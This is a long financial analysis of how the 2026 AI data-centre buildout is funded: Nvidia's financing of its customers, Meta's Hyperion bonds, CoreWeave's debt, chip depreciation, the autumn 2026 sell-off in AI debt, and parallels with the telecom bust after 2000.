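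There is a good case for Nvidia financing its customers. Suppliers in many industries do this, as when carmakers lend to car buyers and aircraft makers help airlines pay for planes. A supplier often understands its customers' business better than a bank does, and can find a new user for the equipment if a customer fails. Kress argues that labs and neoclouds are growing so fast that they could fill more data centres than their credit ratings let them finance. There is also good evidence of strong demand, since customers wanted more AI compute in October 2026 than cloud companies could supply.

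One could once reasonably argue that Nvidia's investments were tiny compared with its revenue. In the first nine months of its previous financial year, Nvidia spent $4.95 billion on shares, about 3% of its sales. A year later, that share was 20%. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* that the value of Nvidia's holdings grew fourteenfold in a year and that many of the companies it has invested in buy its chips.

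Nvidia can still afford these investments. In the six months to July it spent $42.4 billion on shares, while its operations brought in $74.4 billion in cash. It would have more trouble getting the money back quickly, because about half of its holdings were in private companies and temporary restrictions prevented it from selling $37 billion of its $48 billion of listed shares.

Critics worry most about losses that happen at the same time. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed", because a slowdown would hurt both its chip sales and its investments. The guarantees increase this exposure. If OpenAI's growth stalled for several years, Nvidia's OpenAI shares would lose value, OpenAI would need fewer chips, neoclouds would have more unsold capacity for Nvidia to rent, and the Ohio guarantee might come due. Treating these as four separate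 risks would badly underestimate the danger, because the same slowdown could trigger them all.

Minevich adds that the loop can support real growth and still make independent demand look stronger than it is, which is another reason not to judge the buildout by Nvidia's sales alone.

Whether the loop is harmless depends mostly on how much the labs' customers spend. If businesses and consumers pay enough for AI to cover the labs' rent, Nvidia's money has only made construction happen sooner, and the investment ends in real profits. Anthropic may be close to that point. OpenAI still spends far more than it earns, so it relies partly on investors, including Nvidia, to pay its rent.

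### Lucent's loans to its customers

The usual precedent for circular financing is Lucent, a large American maker of telephone equipment. In the late 1990s, many new telecom companies wanted to build networks before they had much income, and Lucent lent them money to buy its equipment. By September 2000, it had committed about $8.1 billion in loans and loan guarantees to customers, roughly 24% of its yearly revenue.

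One of these customers was Winstar, which offered businesses wireless internet and telephone connections. In 1998 Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of its purchases. Investors lost faith in young telecom companies during 2000, and Winstar could no longer raise enough money elsewhere. Lucent then refused to lend more, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001.

Lucent set aside more than $2 billion for bad customer debts in its 2001 financial year, but the collapse in its sales hurt it far more. Revenue fell from about $34 billion in the 2000 financial year to $12 billion in 2002, partly because Lucent had spun off its chip business. Its share price fell from above $80 in December 1999 to below $1 in 2002. Lucent's loans to customers had let it report sales that depended on investors' enthusiasm for those customers, though the loans had not caused the whole telecom boom.

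In October 2026, Nvidia had $118 billion in guarantees and $32 billion in commitments to neoclouds, together equal to about 41% of its revenue over the previous four quarters, compared with 24% for Lucent. However, Nvidia would not have to pay most of this before 2028, and any payments would be spread over many years.

Nvidia is also far stronger financially than Lucent was. Lucent's operations brought in little cash even in good years, while the whole Ohio guarantee is worth less than two quarters of Nvidia's profit. Nvidia has also supported its customers largely by buying their shares. They never have to repay that money, so a lab can miss its targets without defaulting on a debt to Nvidia.

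Nvidia could probably survive losses like those that ruined Lucent, but its weaker customers might not. Winstar failed when its supplier stopped lending after other investors had already left, and a neocloud that relied on Nvidia could fail in the same way.

### A more cautious Nvidia

Nvidia began to sound more careful about financing its customers in November 2026. *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huang had already started to pull back from such deals before he resigned, and that Kress, his temporary replacement, would probably go further. Uberti and colleagues report that Kress told analysts on 17 November that Nvidia would remain disciplined about new deals and would look closely at a customer's strength and plans before helping to finance a data centre.

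Nvidia's figures show no general retreat. Its commitments to neoclouds fell from $36 billion to $32 billion in the quarter, while its guarantees rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'…"실제 수요·자금력 따질 것*. The fall in commitments may not reflect caution, because they also shrink when neoclouds find outside customers. Nvidia said, however, that it could reduce or cancel some of its commitments, and that they take effect only after neoclouds have financed their equipment and put it into operation.

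Huang's return makes it harder to predict how careful Nvidia will be. Nvidia also has a strong reason to keep its customers building, because its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the same quarter. It can cancel or delay some of these orders, but if demand for chips fell, it could still be left with parts it did not need. Helping a struggling neocloud might then look cheaper than losing the sale, at least for a while.

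If Nvidia became more selective, the neoclouds with the weakest finances would probably lose its support first. They would then need lenders to cover the part of each chip purchase that Nvidia had been paying for, which lenders had considered too risky.

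## Data-centre debt and how lenders withdraw

A lender to a data centre expects to be repaid from rent. If the rent stops, the lender can usually sell the buildings or chips that secure the loan. News about AI progress can weaken both sources of repayment, because it changes how much compute tenants want and what buyers would pay for used equipment. The lender's risk depends on the contract. Meta's Hyperion campus and the neocloud CoreWeave are both financed with tens of billions of dollars of debt, but their contracts give lenders very different protection.

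### Meta's Hyperion campus

Hyperion is a data centre of about two gigawatts that Meta is building in Louisiana. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how its financing works:

1. Meta began the project as its only owner. In October 2025 it sold 80% to funds run by Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion and kept 20%.
2. A special-purpose vehicle called Beignet borrowed about $27 billion by selling bonds, which it will repay gradually until 2049.
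3. Meta is the only tenant. It has signed five leases of four years each, starting in 2029, and its rent will pay the bondholders.
4. At each renewal, Meta can leave all or part of the campus. The owners then put that part up for sale, and Meta pays the difference if it sells for less than a guaranteed minimum.

Suppose Meta left in 2033, when the guaranteed minimum was $24 billion and the best offer was $14 billion. Meta would pay the $10 billion difference. *Data Centers* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) explains that the guaranteed amounts are large enough to pay off the bonds. If AI data centres lost much of their value, the loss would therefore fall on Meta before its lenders.

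The project has little room for error by itself. Debt pays for about 90% of it, while 70% to 80% is more common for data centres. *Debt-service coverage* is the cash available to pay a debt divided by the payment due. Schmedders cites Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that Beignet will have $1.12 for every $1 it owes. If that cash fell by 11%, coverage would be

1.12 × 0.89 = 0.997

and the project could no longer pay from its own income. (A summary of a podcast with Van Nieuwerburgh, by 许, in *史上最大投资潮*, gives the ratio as about 1.15, which would allow a fall of 13%.)

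But weak demand for AI would not directly reduce this cash, because Meta owes the same rent whether or not it uses its servers. Meta also bears the cost of construction delays and overruns. The bondholders are therefore mostly relying on Meta to meet these obligations. The rating agency S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.

The arrangement costs Meta about $5.7 billion in extra interest over the life of the bonds, which pay 6.58%, about 1.2 percentage points more than Meta would have paid on ordinary bonds. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet. US accounting rules let it leave out both the later leases and the guarantee because neither payment, considered separately, is likely enough to count, although Meta will certainly have to make one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that this helps Meta keep the high share price of a software company, which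 is worth far more to it than the extra interest.

Meta has a similar arrangement for a campus in El Paso, Texas. Meta owns 20%, funds run by the asset manager BlackRock own the rest, and a financing vehicle called Sopaipilla has raised about $12.5 billion in bonds. If demand for AI collapsed, Meta might want to leave both campuses, and buyers would probably offer little for either. Meta's guarantees are therefore most likely to cost it money when its own business is doing badly.

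### CoreWeave's loans

CoreWeave had about $50 billion of debt in October 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in EconoTimes' *Data Center Stocks Fall as Investors Reassess AI Expansion Timeline* (2026). The company has no rich parent to guarantee that debt, and its credit rating is below *investment grade*, the range in which rating agencies consider default unlikely.

The company borrows mainly through unsecured bonds, which are a claim on the company as a whole, and secured loans, which each depend on particular customer contracts. Payments from those customers go to the secured lenders first. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found two loan agreements that cap lending at 90 cents on the dollar for an investment-grade customer and 75 cents for anyone else, including the leading AI labs.

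If these caps apply to the cost of the equipment, $1 billion of CoreWeave's own money is enough to buy $10 billion of chips for a customer like Microsoft, but only $4 billion for one like OpenAI. If a lender lowered the second cap to 60 cents on the dollar, the $4 billion would fall to $2.5 billion.

Schmedders points out two weaknesses in CoreWeave's finances. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of its revenue in 2025, so losing that one customer could be disastrous. One of its loans also lasts about 24 months longer than the average contract behind it. If CoreWeave repaid a $6 billion loan evenly over six years, and the customer's contract lasted four, it would still owe $2 billion when the contract ended and would have to find someone to rent four-year-old chips. Nvidia's promise to rent unsold capacity would help until 2032.

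A financially strong customer doesn't remove all of a lender's risk. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, notes that customers' obligation to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the capacity. If a data centre opens late, the lender may have to wait for its money even if the customer can pay.

### What an old chip is worth

Chips are unusual collateral because they lose value quickly and at an uncertain rate. Stefan Hepp writes for Chicago Booth that faster chips displace existing ones every two or three years, and nobody yet knows what a used one is worth. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) warns that chips are losing value faster than their leases run down. Van Nieuwerburgh puts their useful life at four to six years.

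The hyperscalers have lengthened the period over which they spread the cost of their equipment, which increases reported profits. A company that buys $12 billion of chips and spreads the cost over four years records $3 billion a year. If it spreads the cost over six years, it records only $2 billion a year, though it has paid the supplier the same amount. But if the chips stop being useful after four years, the company has to record the remaining $4 billion as a loss.

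People in the industry often argue that old chips will always find a user because so many customers want capacity. They can be right even if a chip stops being the best available after two years, because it may still earn money after six. A chip is worth running as long as the rent it earns exceeds the cost of electricity and upkeep.

A chip that rents for $10,000 in its first year and costs $2,000 a year to run is worth running for eight years if its rent falls by 20% a year, but only five if its rent falls by 30% a year. The table shows what a buyer might pay for the chip after two years, calculated as the total remaining rent minus running costs, ignoring interest.

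| News when the chip is two years old | Years it can still earn money | Resale value |
|---|---|---|
| None, and rent keeps falling 20% a year | 6 | $11,600 |
| Faster chips are coming, so rent will fall 30% a year from now on | 4 | $8,200 |
| Demand is weak, so rent drops by a quarter at once and then falls 20% a year | 4 | $6,200 |

If a lender is still owed $9,000 on this chip, selling it would cover the debt in the first case but not in the other two. Running costs stay the same when weak demand lowers the rent, so a 25% fall in rent roughly halves the chip's resale value.

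A faster chip nearly always hurts the owners of older ones, because they compete for the same work. A more efficient AI model, however, may also run on older chips and make them more productive, so it lowers their resale value only if total demand for chips falls, as investors feared after DeepSeek R1. Better hardware could therefore hurt lenders who financed the older chips even during a boom, if it arrives sooner than they assumed when they made the loan.

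Buildings last longer than chips but can also become outdated. In a leased data centre, the tenant owns the computing equipment and the landlord provides the building and power (Markus' Academy, *Data Centers*). Hyperion's bondholders therefore have less reason than CoreWeave's lenders to worry about chip prices. But new chips may need more power and cooling than an old building can supply. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that many data centres are custom-built for one tenant and expensive to convert.

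Some lenders protect themselves by having the chipmaker guarantee the chips' resale value. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a vehicle to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for too little, their maker, Broadcom, would cover the shortfall. The lenders with the safest claims charge an interest rate close to what Broadcom pays on its own debt, while those with junior claims depend on the chips for repayment.

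Hepp sees a flaw in this guarantee. If several AI labs stopped paying at once, many used chips would come up for sale and their price would fall. Broadcom would then owe the most just as its own sales were collapsing. A guarantee from a company outside the AI industry would be safer, but such a company has little reason to give one.

### From falling bond prices to refused loans

Lenders usually cannot take back money they have already lent. If Pimco, one of the world's largest bond investors, sells its Hyperion bonds, it gets cash from another investor, and the project keeps its $27 billion. But the sale price affects the interest rate the next borrower has to pay.

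A bond pays fixed interest, so a buyer who pays less for it earns a higher yield. For example, a bond that pays 9.75% a year and has five years left yields about 15% if its price falls to 82 cents on the dollar. Nobody would then lend the same company new money at 9.75%, because they could earn 15% by buying the old bond.

Higher interest can reduce lending even if lenders accept the same margin of safety as before. Suppose a new project with Hyperion's cost and rent wants to borrow $27.3 billion and repay it in equal instalments over 20 years. Its credit spread then rises by 1.18 percentage points, the typical increase for data-centre projects in the autumn of 2026.

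| | Before | After, same loan | After, smaller loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 6.58% | 7.76% | 7.76% |
| Loan | $27.3 billion | $27.3 billion | $24.9 billion |
| Yearly payment | $2.49 billion | $2.73 billion | $2.49 billion |
| Debt-service coverage | 1.12 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Money needed from the owners | $3.1 billion | $3.1 billion | $5.5 billion |

To keep coverage at 1.12, the project can borrow only $24.9 billion. That is just 9% less, but the owners have to put in over 75% more of their own money. They could also ask the tenant for higher rent, which a company like Meta could afford more easily than an AI lab.

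Lenders whose concerns go beyond the interest rate also tighten other loan terms. They may lend less against each dollar of equipment, insist on a customer with a better credit rating, or demand a guarantee. Existing loans can become stricter automatically. Hepp notes that some contracts compare the debt with the current value of the collateral, so a fall in chip prices can force the borrower to act even if it is paying on time.

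As with software firms, the danger is greatest when a loan falls due. Suppose a project borrowed $750 million against property worth $1 billion and has to repay the whole loan this year. If the property is now worth $800 million and a new lender will provide three-quarters of its value, the project gets $600 million and has to find $150 million elsewhere. If it can't, it may default even if it has paid its interest on time for years.

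Long bonds such as Hyperion's reduce this danger. PREA Quarterly reports that they have pushed much of the refinancing further into the future. But loans for individual projects often mature much sooner, and even a borrower with no debt due for twenty years needs new loans to keep building.

### The fall in AI debt in autumn 2026

CoreWeave's bonds were among the first to fall sharply. On 13 October its bonds due in 2031 closed at their highest yield since the company sold them. The next day some traded at a yield of 15.21%, more than ten percentage points above government bonds, which is about the level at which investors call a bond distressed. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Cape Fear Advisors, investors thought CoreWeave probably could not sell any more unsecured bonds.

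Jensen Huang, whose company owns part of CoreWeave, said that week that neoclouds' cost of capital was falling. CoreWeave's filings don't support this. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave had taken on two kinds of debt twice each since the spring, and that both kinds cost more the second time.

Pimco also seemed to have become more cautious. Its funds bought about $18 billion of the Hyperion bonds in 2025, and within months the price rose from 100 to 110 cents on the dollar, giving them a gain of almost $2 billion. In April 2026 Pimco bought another $10 billion of debt for an Oracle data centre. By late October it had sold about half of each investment, according to a Bloomberg report that Schmedders cites. This may have been ordinary profit-taking, since Pimco sold at a gain and kept the other half. But a developer hoping to sell Pimco another $18 billion of bonds would have had reason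 to worry.

On 30 October S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative, meaning it might lower Meta's credit rating within about two years. S&P doubted that Meta could earn as much from AI as its competitors and was unsure how long the heavy spending would last, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). S&P expected Meta's capital spending to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027. Meta's debt, about a tenth of a year's earnings in 2025, could exceed a full year's earnings by 2027.

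That would still be a modest debt for such a profitable company. S&P left Meta's rating at AA-, and even a one-notch cut would keep it well within investment grade. But S&P also changed the outlook to negative for Beignet and Sopaipilla. Investors who had bought bonds from both vehicles to spread their risk learned that doubts about one tenant could affect nearly $40 billion of debt.

Weaker borrowers suffered most of the damage. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) reports a Reuters comparison of 110 AI-related bonds due between 2029 and 2033. The table shows the median rise in credit spreads over the three months to early December.

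| Borrower | Rise in credit spread, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Large cloud companies as a group | 0.18 |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |

An extra 0.15 percentage points of interest on $100 billion of new bonds costs $150 million a year, which the four largest cloud companies would hardly notice. Oracle owes far more than they do relative to the cash it generates, and it relies on its huge contract with OpenAI. Investors now treat it more like a data-centre project than like Microsoft.

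News about AI revenue probably contributed to the fall. CoreWeave's bonds reached their highest yield five days after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was earning less than investors had thought. Reuters attributed the wider sell-off to fears that AI would not earn enough, soon enough, to justify the debt. Rising interest rates can't explain the figures in the table, because those figures are credit spreads, which exclude the yield on government bonds.

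Schmedders blames the huge supply of new bonds for at least some of the decline in prices, because investors want a higher return before they put more of their money into one industry. But Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also sold enormous amounts of debt, and their spreads barely moved, so investors must also have become more doubtful that the weaker borrowers would repay them.

Lending did not stop, even for CoreWeave. In late November it was preparing a loan of about $4.5 billion, secured by chips and a contract with Meta, at an interest rate of 7% to 7.5%, about half the yield on its unsecured bonds in October. It expected the loan to pay for more than 90% of the equipment. The lenders were relying on Meta's credit and their claim to the chips, so the loan is weak evidence of their confidence in CoreWeave itself.

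By December 2026, lenders had withdrawn mainly from companies without a strong customer or guarantor. This is a serious problem for a neocloud that wants to build before it finds customers, but matters much less for a project with a long lease to Microsoft.

### How large the losses could be

In its *Financial Stability Review* of May 2026, before most of the fall in AI debt, the ECB expected direct losses from American private credit to be limited in the euro area, because investors there held relatively little of it. The simulation by Cera and colleagues, in the same review, also suggested that direct losses would be limited. The ECB worried more that investors who lost confidence in American private credit might also sell European private loans and risky public bonds, even where the borrowers had nothing to do with AI.

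In November, ECB economists found similarities between the debt funding data centres and borrowing in the years before 2008, according to Lichtenberg's summary. These include debts that don't appear on balance sheets, loans that last longer than the equipment they pay for, and heavy borrowing outside the banks. Companies could end up having to take the hidden debts onto their own balance sheets. In December 2007, Citigroup said it would do this with $49 billion of assets from separate investment vehicles, to prevent ratings downgrades and forced sales.

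The ECB expects the hyperscalers to be affected more slowly. If their earnings disappointed, the debt for the buildout would gradually appear in their accounts, and their credit ratings would fall. Good technical news could also start the trouble. The Brussels Times reports that the ECB said competition from cheaper AI models, along with worries about financing, could lower the value of AI companies.

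The ECB found that euro-area banks have little direct exposure to AI. American banks are more involved. According to 许, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that off-balance-sheet structures like Hyperion's have about $1.4 trillion of debt and that banks hold roughly half of it, but he thinks it is too early to call this a danger to the whole financial system.

Hepp's estimate of the losses supports that caution. He calculated that lenders would lose about $60 billion to $140 billion if a severe shock cut the value of AI-related shares by $10 trillion to $14 trillion. Private-credit funds would take the first losses, which would eventually reach the pension plans, endowments and insurers that invest in them. Banks would lose less because borrowers usually have to repay them first.

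These figures depend on the hyperscalers staying solvent. If one stopped paying its rent, the losses could be much larger than Hepp's estimate. Hepp's view that the hyperscalers are not in financial difficulty seems right, even for Meta. EconoTimes' *S&P Keeps Meta's AA- Rating but Turns Outlook Negative* (2026) reports that Meta's free cash flow was negative $2.12 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is small for a company that planned to spend at least $135 billion on construction and equipment that year.

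Lenders can stop making new loans before they lose much money. The BIS warns that private-credit investors may become less willing to lend in bad times, just as financing vehicles need to refinance and guarantees come due. Schmedders thinks a large tenant could cause lenders to pull back merely by cutting its spending plans. The tenant would keep paying rent on its existing data centres, and the lenders behind them would be repaid, but those lenders might refuse to finance new ones.

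## How falling prices stop construction, and who could keep paying

When a company's shares fall, it still has the money it has already raised and can keep building. The lower price matters once the company needs to raise more, or once its managers begin to suspect that investors are right to value it less.

### When a lower share price stops a project

Suppose a neocloud has 500 million shares at $100 each, so it is worth $50 billion. To raise $10 billion for a data centre that will be worth $12 billion, it has to sell 100 million new shares. The old shareholders then own 83% of a company worth $62 billion, so their stake rises from $50 billion to $51.7 billion.

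Now suppose the share price drops to $50, but the managers still believe the company is worth $50 billion. To pay for the data centre, they would have to sell 200 million shares, which would leave the old shareholders with 71% of the $62 billion, or $44.3 billion. That is $5.7 billion less than if the company didn't build, even though the data centre is as good as before. The more firmly the managers believe in AI, the less willing they will be to sell shares at that price.

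Borrowing gets harder too. Shareholders' money absorbs losses before lenders lose anything, so lenders look less protected when the share price falls, and they may tighten their terms.

A company with plenty of cash can keep building when prices fall, but its managers may still lose confidence. Meta's shares fell by almost two-thirds in 2022, and some shareholders publicly demanded that it spend less. Meta could easily have afforded the $34 billion or more it had planned to spend on capital projects in 2023, but it spent about $28 billion.

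### Caballero's argument that a boom can pay for itself

*Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) argues that when prices fall can determine whether the buildout has a lasting effect. In its model, AI makes rich households richer, and their extra saving lowers interest rates, which makes it worth maintaining much more capital.

The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of AI capital. Only a period of excessive optimism can move it from the low level to the high one, because investors with accurate expectations would see that early data centres earn too little to justify the prices needed.

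Optimism leads to construction through q, the market value of existing capital divided by the cost of replacing it:

Yearly growth of capital = ψ × ln(q) − δ

Here ψ measures how strongly construction responds to prices, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Caballero's charts set ψ to 0.4 and δ to 5%. With these values, capital grows 11% a year if q is 1.5. If q drops by about a quarter, to 1.13, growth stops and companies only replace what wears out.

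The optimism fades as investors see that actual returns are lower than they expected. If they start out expecting an extra return of x₀ and nothing confirms it, after t years they expect

x = x₀ ÷ (1 + h₀t)

where h₀ measures how quickly they change their minds at first. Investors who expect an extra 6 percentage points, with h₀ at 1, expect only 1.5 points after three years. Investors who start at 4 points but learn slowly, with h₀ at 0.2, still expect 2.5. Stubborn optimism can therefore pay for more construction than great optimism that soon disappears.

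Each new data centre reduces the optimism needed to keep construction going. If investors stay optimistic until there is enough capital, share prices fall gradually and Caballero expects the capital to remain in use. If they lose hope earlier, prices drop suddenly and the economy slides back to where it began, even though the technology may be just as good.

In Caballero's first version, a loss of confidence could cause a self-fulfilling crash. In the June 2026 version, disappointing returns gradually reduce optimism. If that is right, a year of weak AI revenue matters more than one bad week.

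The model shows that a boom could fail for lack of time, but it doesn't estimate how likely this is. Its numbers are illustrative, nobody knows how much capital would be enough, and it leaves out bankruptcies. It also assumes capital wears out slowly. After five years without construction, 78% of the capital would remain if it wore out at 5% a year, but only 37% would remain at 20% a year, which is closer to the rate for AI chips.

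### Who has to stop first

Builders that spend more than they earn and have no other business are the most exposed.

| Builder | How it pays for the next project | What happened in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Neoclouds** | Loans against contracts and chips, new shares | CoreWeave's shares fell 23.6% in one week of October |
| **AI labs** | Sales and investors | OpenAI lowered its funding target by a third |
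| **Developers** | Project loans, bonds, listings | Three companies postponed or cancelled listings |
| **Oracle** | Bonds, backed partly by its contract with OpenAI | Its credit spread rose by 1.78 percentage points |
| **Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft** | Income, savings and cheap bonds | They spent more than ever |

The order is approximate, because a builder's position depends on its customers. A developer that relies on OpenAI, for example, is almost as exposed as OpenAI itself. Neoclouds also differ widely. Some industry executives expect their number to fall from several hundred to between seven and ten, according to *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어* (정, 2026).

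### Cancelled listings and OpenAI's smaller funding round

Firmus, an Australian data-centre operator that began as a bitcoin miner, planned to raise up to $5.5 billion by listing its shares. 杨 reports in *英伟达支持的Firmus取消IPO，AI数据中心融资遇冷* that it asked for 11 Australian dollars a share. That valued Firmus at about US$30 billion, roughly three times its value in a private funding round less than two months earlier. It had built 42 megawatts of the roughly one gigawatt it planned.

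Investors refused to buy the shares, even after Firmus cut the price to 8 Australian dollars, and the company withdrew the listing in October. Morningstar estimated Firmus's debt at about US$30 billion, roughly equal to the value of its shares at the original price. At 8.25 Australian dollars, the shares would have been worth about US$7 billion less than the debt. Many investors might have turned down the offer even in a good market.

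SB Energy, which is to build OpenAI's Ohio campus, paused its presentations to investors in late September. The SEC had asked more questions, and investors doubted that a company so dependent on OpenAI was worth about $60 billion. The pause came before Nvidia's record high on 6 October, so the falls that followed cannot have caused it.

AirTrunk's case is the clearest sign that the sell-off itself stopped a listing. AsiaOne's *AirTrunk to delay Singapore IPO, WSJ reports* (2026) cites two people who said the data-centre operator had put a $1.5 billion share sale on hold because of market conditions. AirTrunk had planned to list a property trust, which owns buildings and pays out the rent. Listing one lets a developer sell finished data centres and use the money to build new ones.

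Money was still available despite these cancellations. Firmus and AirTrunk had hoped to raise about $7 billion between them, less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised in November. The British neocloud Nscale had just raised $3.36 billion ahead of its own listing. Cheng (2026) notes in *Firmus Technologies withdraws ASX IPO as investors question AI infrastructure risk* that other companies in the region were still speeding up construction.

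OpenAI's difficulties matter more because so many builders depend on the rent it pays. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, reports that the company lowered its target from $30 billion to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments. By early November it had secured about $11 billion, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). A month later OpenAI was still struggling to complete the round, which Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, attributes to doubts about its valuation.

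At OpenAI's proposed valuation of $1.25 trillion, $20 billion buys 1.6% of the company. OpenAI could probably have raised more at a lower valuation, so the shortfall reflects investors' resistance to the price more than a refusal to invest. The missing $10 billion is small compared with OpenAI's cash of more than $130 billion. The shortfall would matter much more if it recurred every year, or if a slump spoiled the stock-market listing that Deutscher says OpenAI plans for 2027.

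### Delayed sites

At least 47 large American data-centre projects were delayed, withdrawn or refused between January and mid-October 2026, according to a count reported in The Yeshiva World's *AI BUILDOUT STUMBLES*. The count is weak evidence of a shortage of money because it does not separate lack of funding from other causes, such as missing power connections and permits.

Oracle's project in New Mexico shows that a data centre can run late even when the tenant wants it. Officials delayed permits for its power supply, and Oracle declared *force majeure*, a claim that events beyond its control excuse it from part of a contract. Oracle has kept its planned opening date, but Rao (2026) reports in *Oracle force majeure on US data center showcases AI infrastructure risks* that it may try to postpone its lease payments. If it succeeds, lenders may have to wait for their money even though demand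 for the data centre has not changed.

Politics could delay more sites. After the November elections, OpenAI discussed whether to revise the capacity it expects in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

A builder that has trouble getting funding can also lose its customer. Nscale has a $45 billion contract to supply Anthropic from a site in West Virginia. Anthropic may reportedly be able to cancel if Nscale fails to finance the site or misses its deadline. Lenders who hesitate because they fear a project will fail could therefore make that failure more likely.

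### Why total spending has not fallen yet

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for the whole year totaled between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The top of that range was $5 billion lower than in July because other companies were late delivering capacity to Microsoft.

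All the available evidence suggests that spending will rise in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars between them.

Investors disliked some of this. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, their worst day ever, after its search business grew more slowly than analysts expected. Amazon's fell about 7% (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), while Microsoft's rose. But the companies announced their plans before these falls and the larger ones in November. Their next results, early in 2027, will be a better test of whether the falls have changed those plans.

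The four companies also have less money to spare. Their combined free cash flow over the previous twelve months was about $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. Bankruptcy seems a distant danger, because a company with profitable older businesses can stop building long before it runs out of money.

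Even if companies had already begun to plan fewer data centres, total spending might not show it for a year or more. Suppose that companies pay for each project in equal parts over eight quarters, and that the value of new projects has been growing 15% a quarter. If they then cut new projects by a fifth and held them at that level, total spending would still be about 26% higher a year later, because the new projects would be worth more than the older ones that companies had finished paying for.

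Existing contracts add to the delay, because signed leases and firm orders for chips are much harder to abandon than options on land. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, though these also cover energy and equipment that it will sell to others. It had another $152 billion of obligations such as leases that had not yet begun.

A half-finished site is usually worth finishing. If news reduces the expected value of a $41 billion campus to $30 billion, an owner who has spent nothing should cancel it. An owner who has already spent $15 billion needs only $26 billion more to get a campus worth $30 billion, and should continue. But this assumes somebody will lend the $26 billion. An owner short of money might complete the buildings and put off buying chips, which make up most of the cost and arrive late in construction.

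So companies usually cut plans first, then orders, and construction last. But neoclouds may have to stop mid-project because they need each new loan to pay the next bill.

### The telecom bust after 2000

American telecom companies went through the whole sequence. A 1996 law opened local telephone markets to competition, and new companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many believed internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, a claim WorldCom, one of the largest operators, helped to spread. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that traffic was doubling about once a year. Over three years, that means about eightfold growth, compared with almost 2,000-fold at the rate WorldCom claimed.

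Better technology made the surplus worse. Engineers learned to send many colours of light through one fibre, so each cable could carry far more data. The extra capacity reduced the price that owners of existing cables could charge.

Technology shares peaked in March 2000. Telecom companies' capital spending reached roughly $120 billion that year and fell by about half by 2003. Winstar failed in 2001, and Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, failed in January 2002. That July, after an accounting fraud, WorldCom filed what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Telecom companies and their suppliers cut hundreds of thousands of jobs.

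By widely quoted estimates, less than 5% of the country's fibre carried any traffic in 2001. Home broadband and online video helped demand catch up, but this took much of the decade. Most of the original investors did not benefit. In 2003 a Singaporean state-owned company bought over 60% of Global Crossing for $250 million, although its network had cost more than $10 billion. Regional telephone companies with steady incomes bought other survivors, including what was left of WorldCom.

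Some of the differences between AI and fibre are reassuring. The cables stood unused, whereas Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that customers still wanted more capacity than the company had. The hyperscalers are also far richer than most of the companies that laid fibre. But shortages can end quickly when a lot of capacity is under construction.

The comparison with fibre is too optimistic about what would remain after a crash. Fibre lasts for decades, so it was still usable when people wanted it. Most of the money spent on an AI campus buys computing equipment that may be obsolete within a few years. Someone who bought the campus after a long slump would get useful buildings and power connections, but would have to replace most of the rest.

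### Private buyers and sovereign funds

The companies most likely to rescue a failed neocloud are those that need its data centres. If the four largest hyperscalers cut their planned spending by a fifth, they would free up about $146 billion a year, nearly three times CoreWeave's debt. But they would be buying finished data centres at a discount instead of building their own, so construction would still slow even though existing data centres would keep running.

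Sovereign funds, which invest a state's money, can wait longer for a return than most private lenders. Investors from the United Arab Emirates, which has very large sovereign funds, are leading OpenAI's funding round with the investment firm Coatue. Even so, OpenAI had trouble raising $20 billion. Governments may also object to foreign owners. For example, a Hong Kong company withdrew from the purchase of Global Crossing after American officials raised security concerns.

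### What governments and central banks could do

The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates to make borrowing cheaper for everyone, though high inflation made that difficult in late 2026. It could also support the bond market directly. In March 2020 it announced it would buy corporate bonds, with capacity for up to $750 billion of support. Credit spreads fell sharply, and the Fed bought only about $14 billion.

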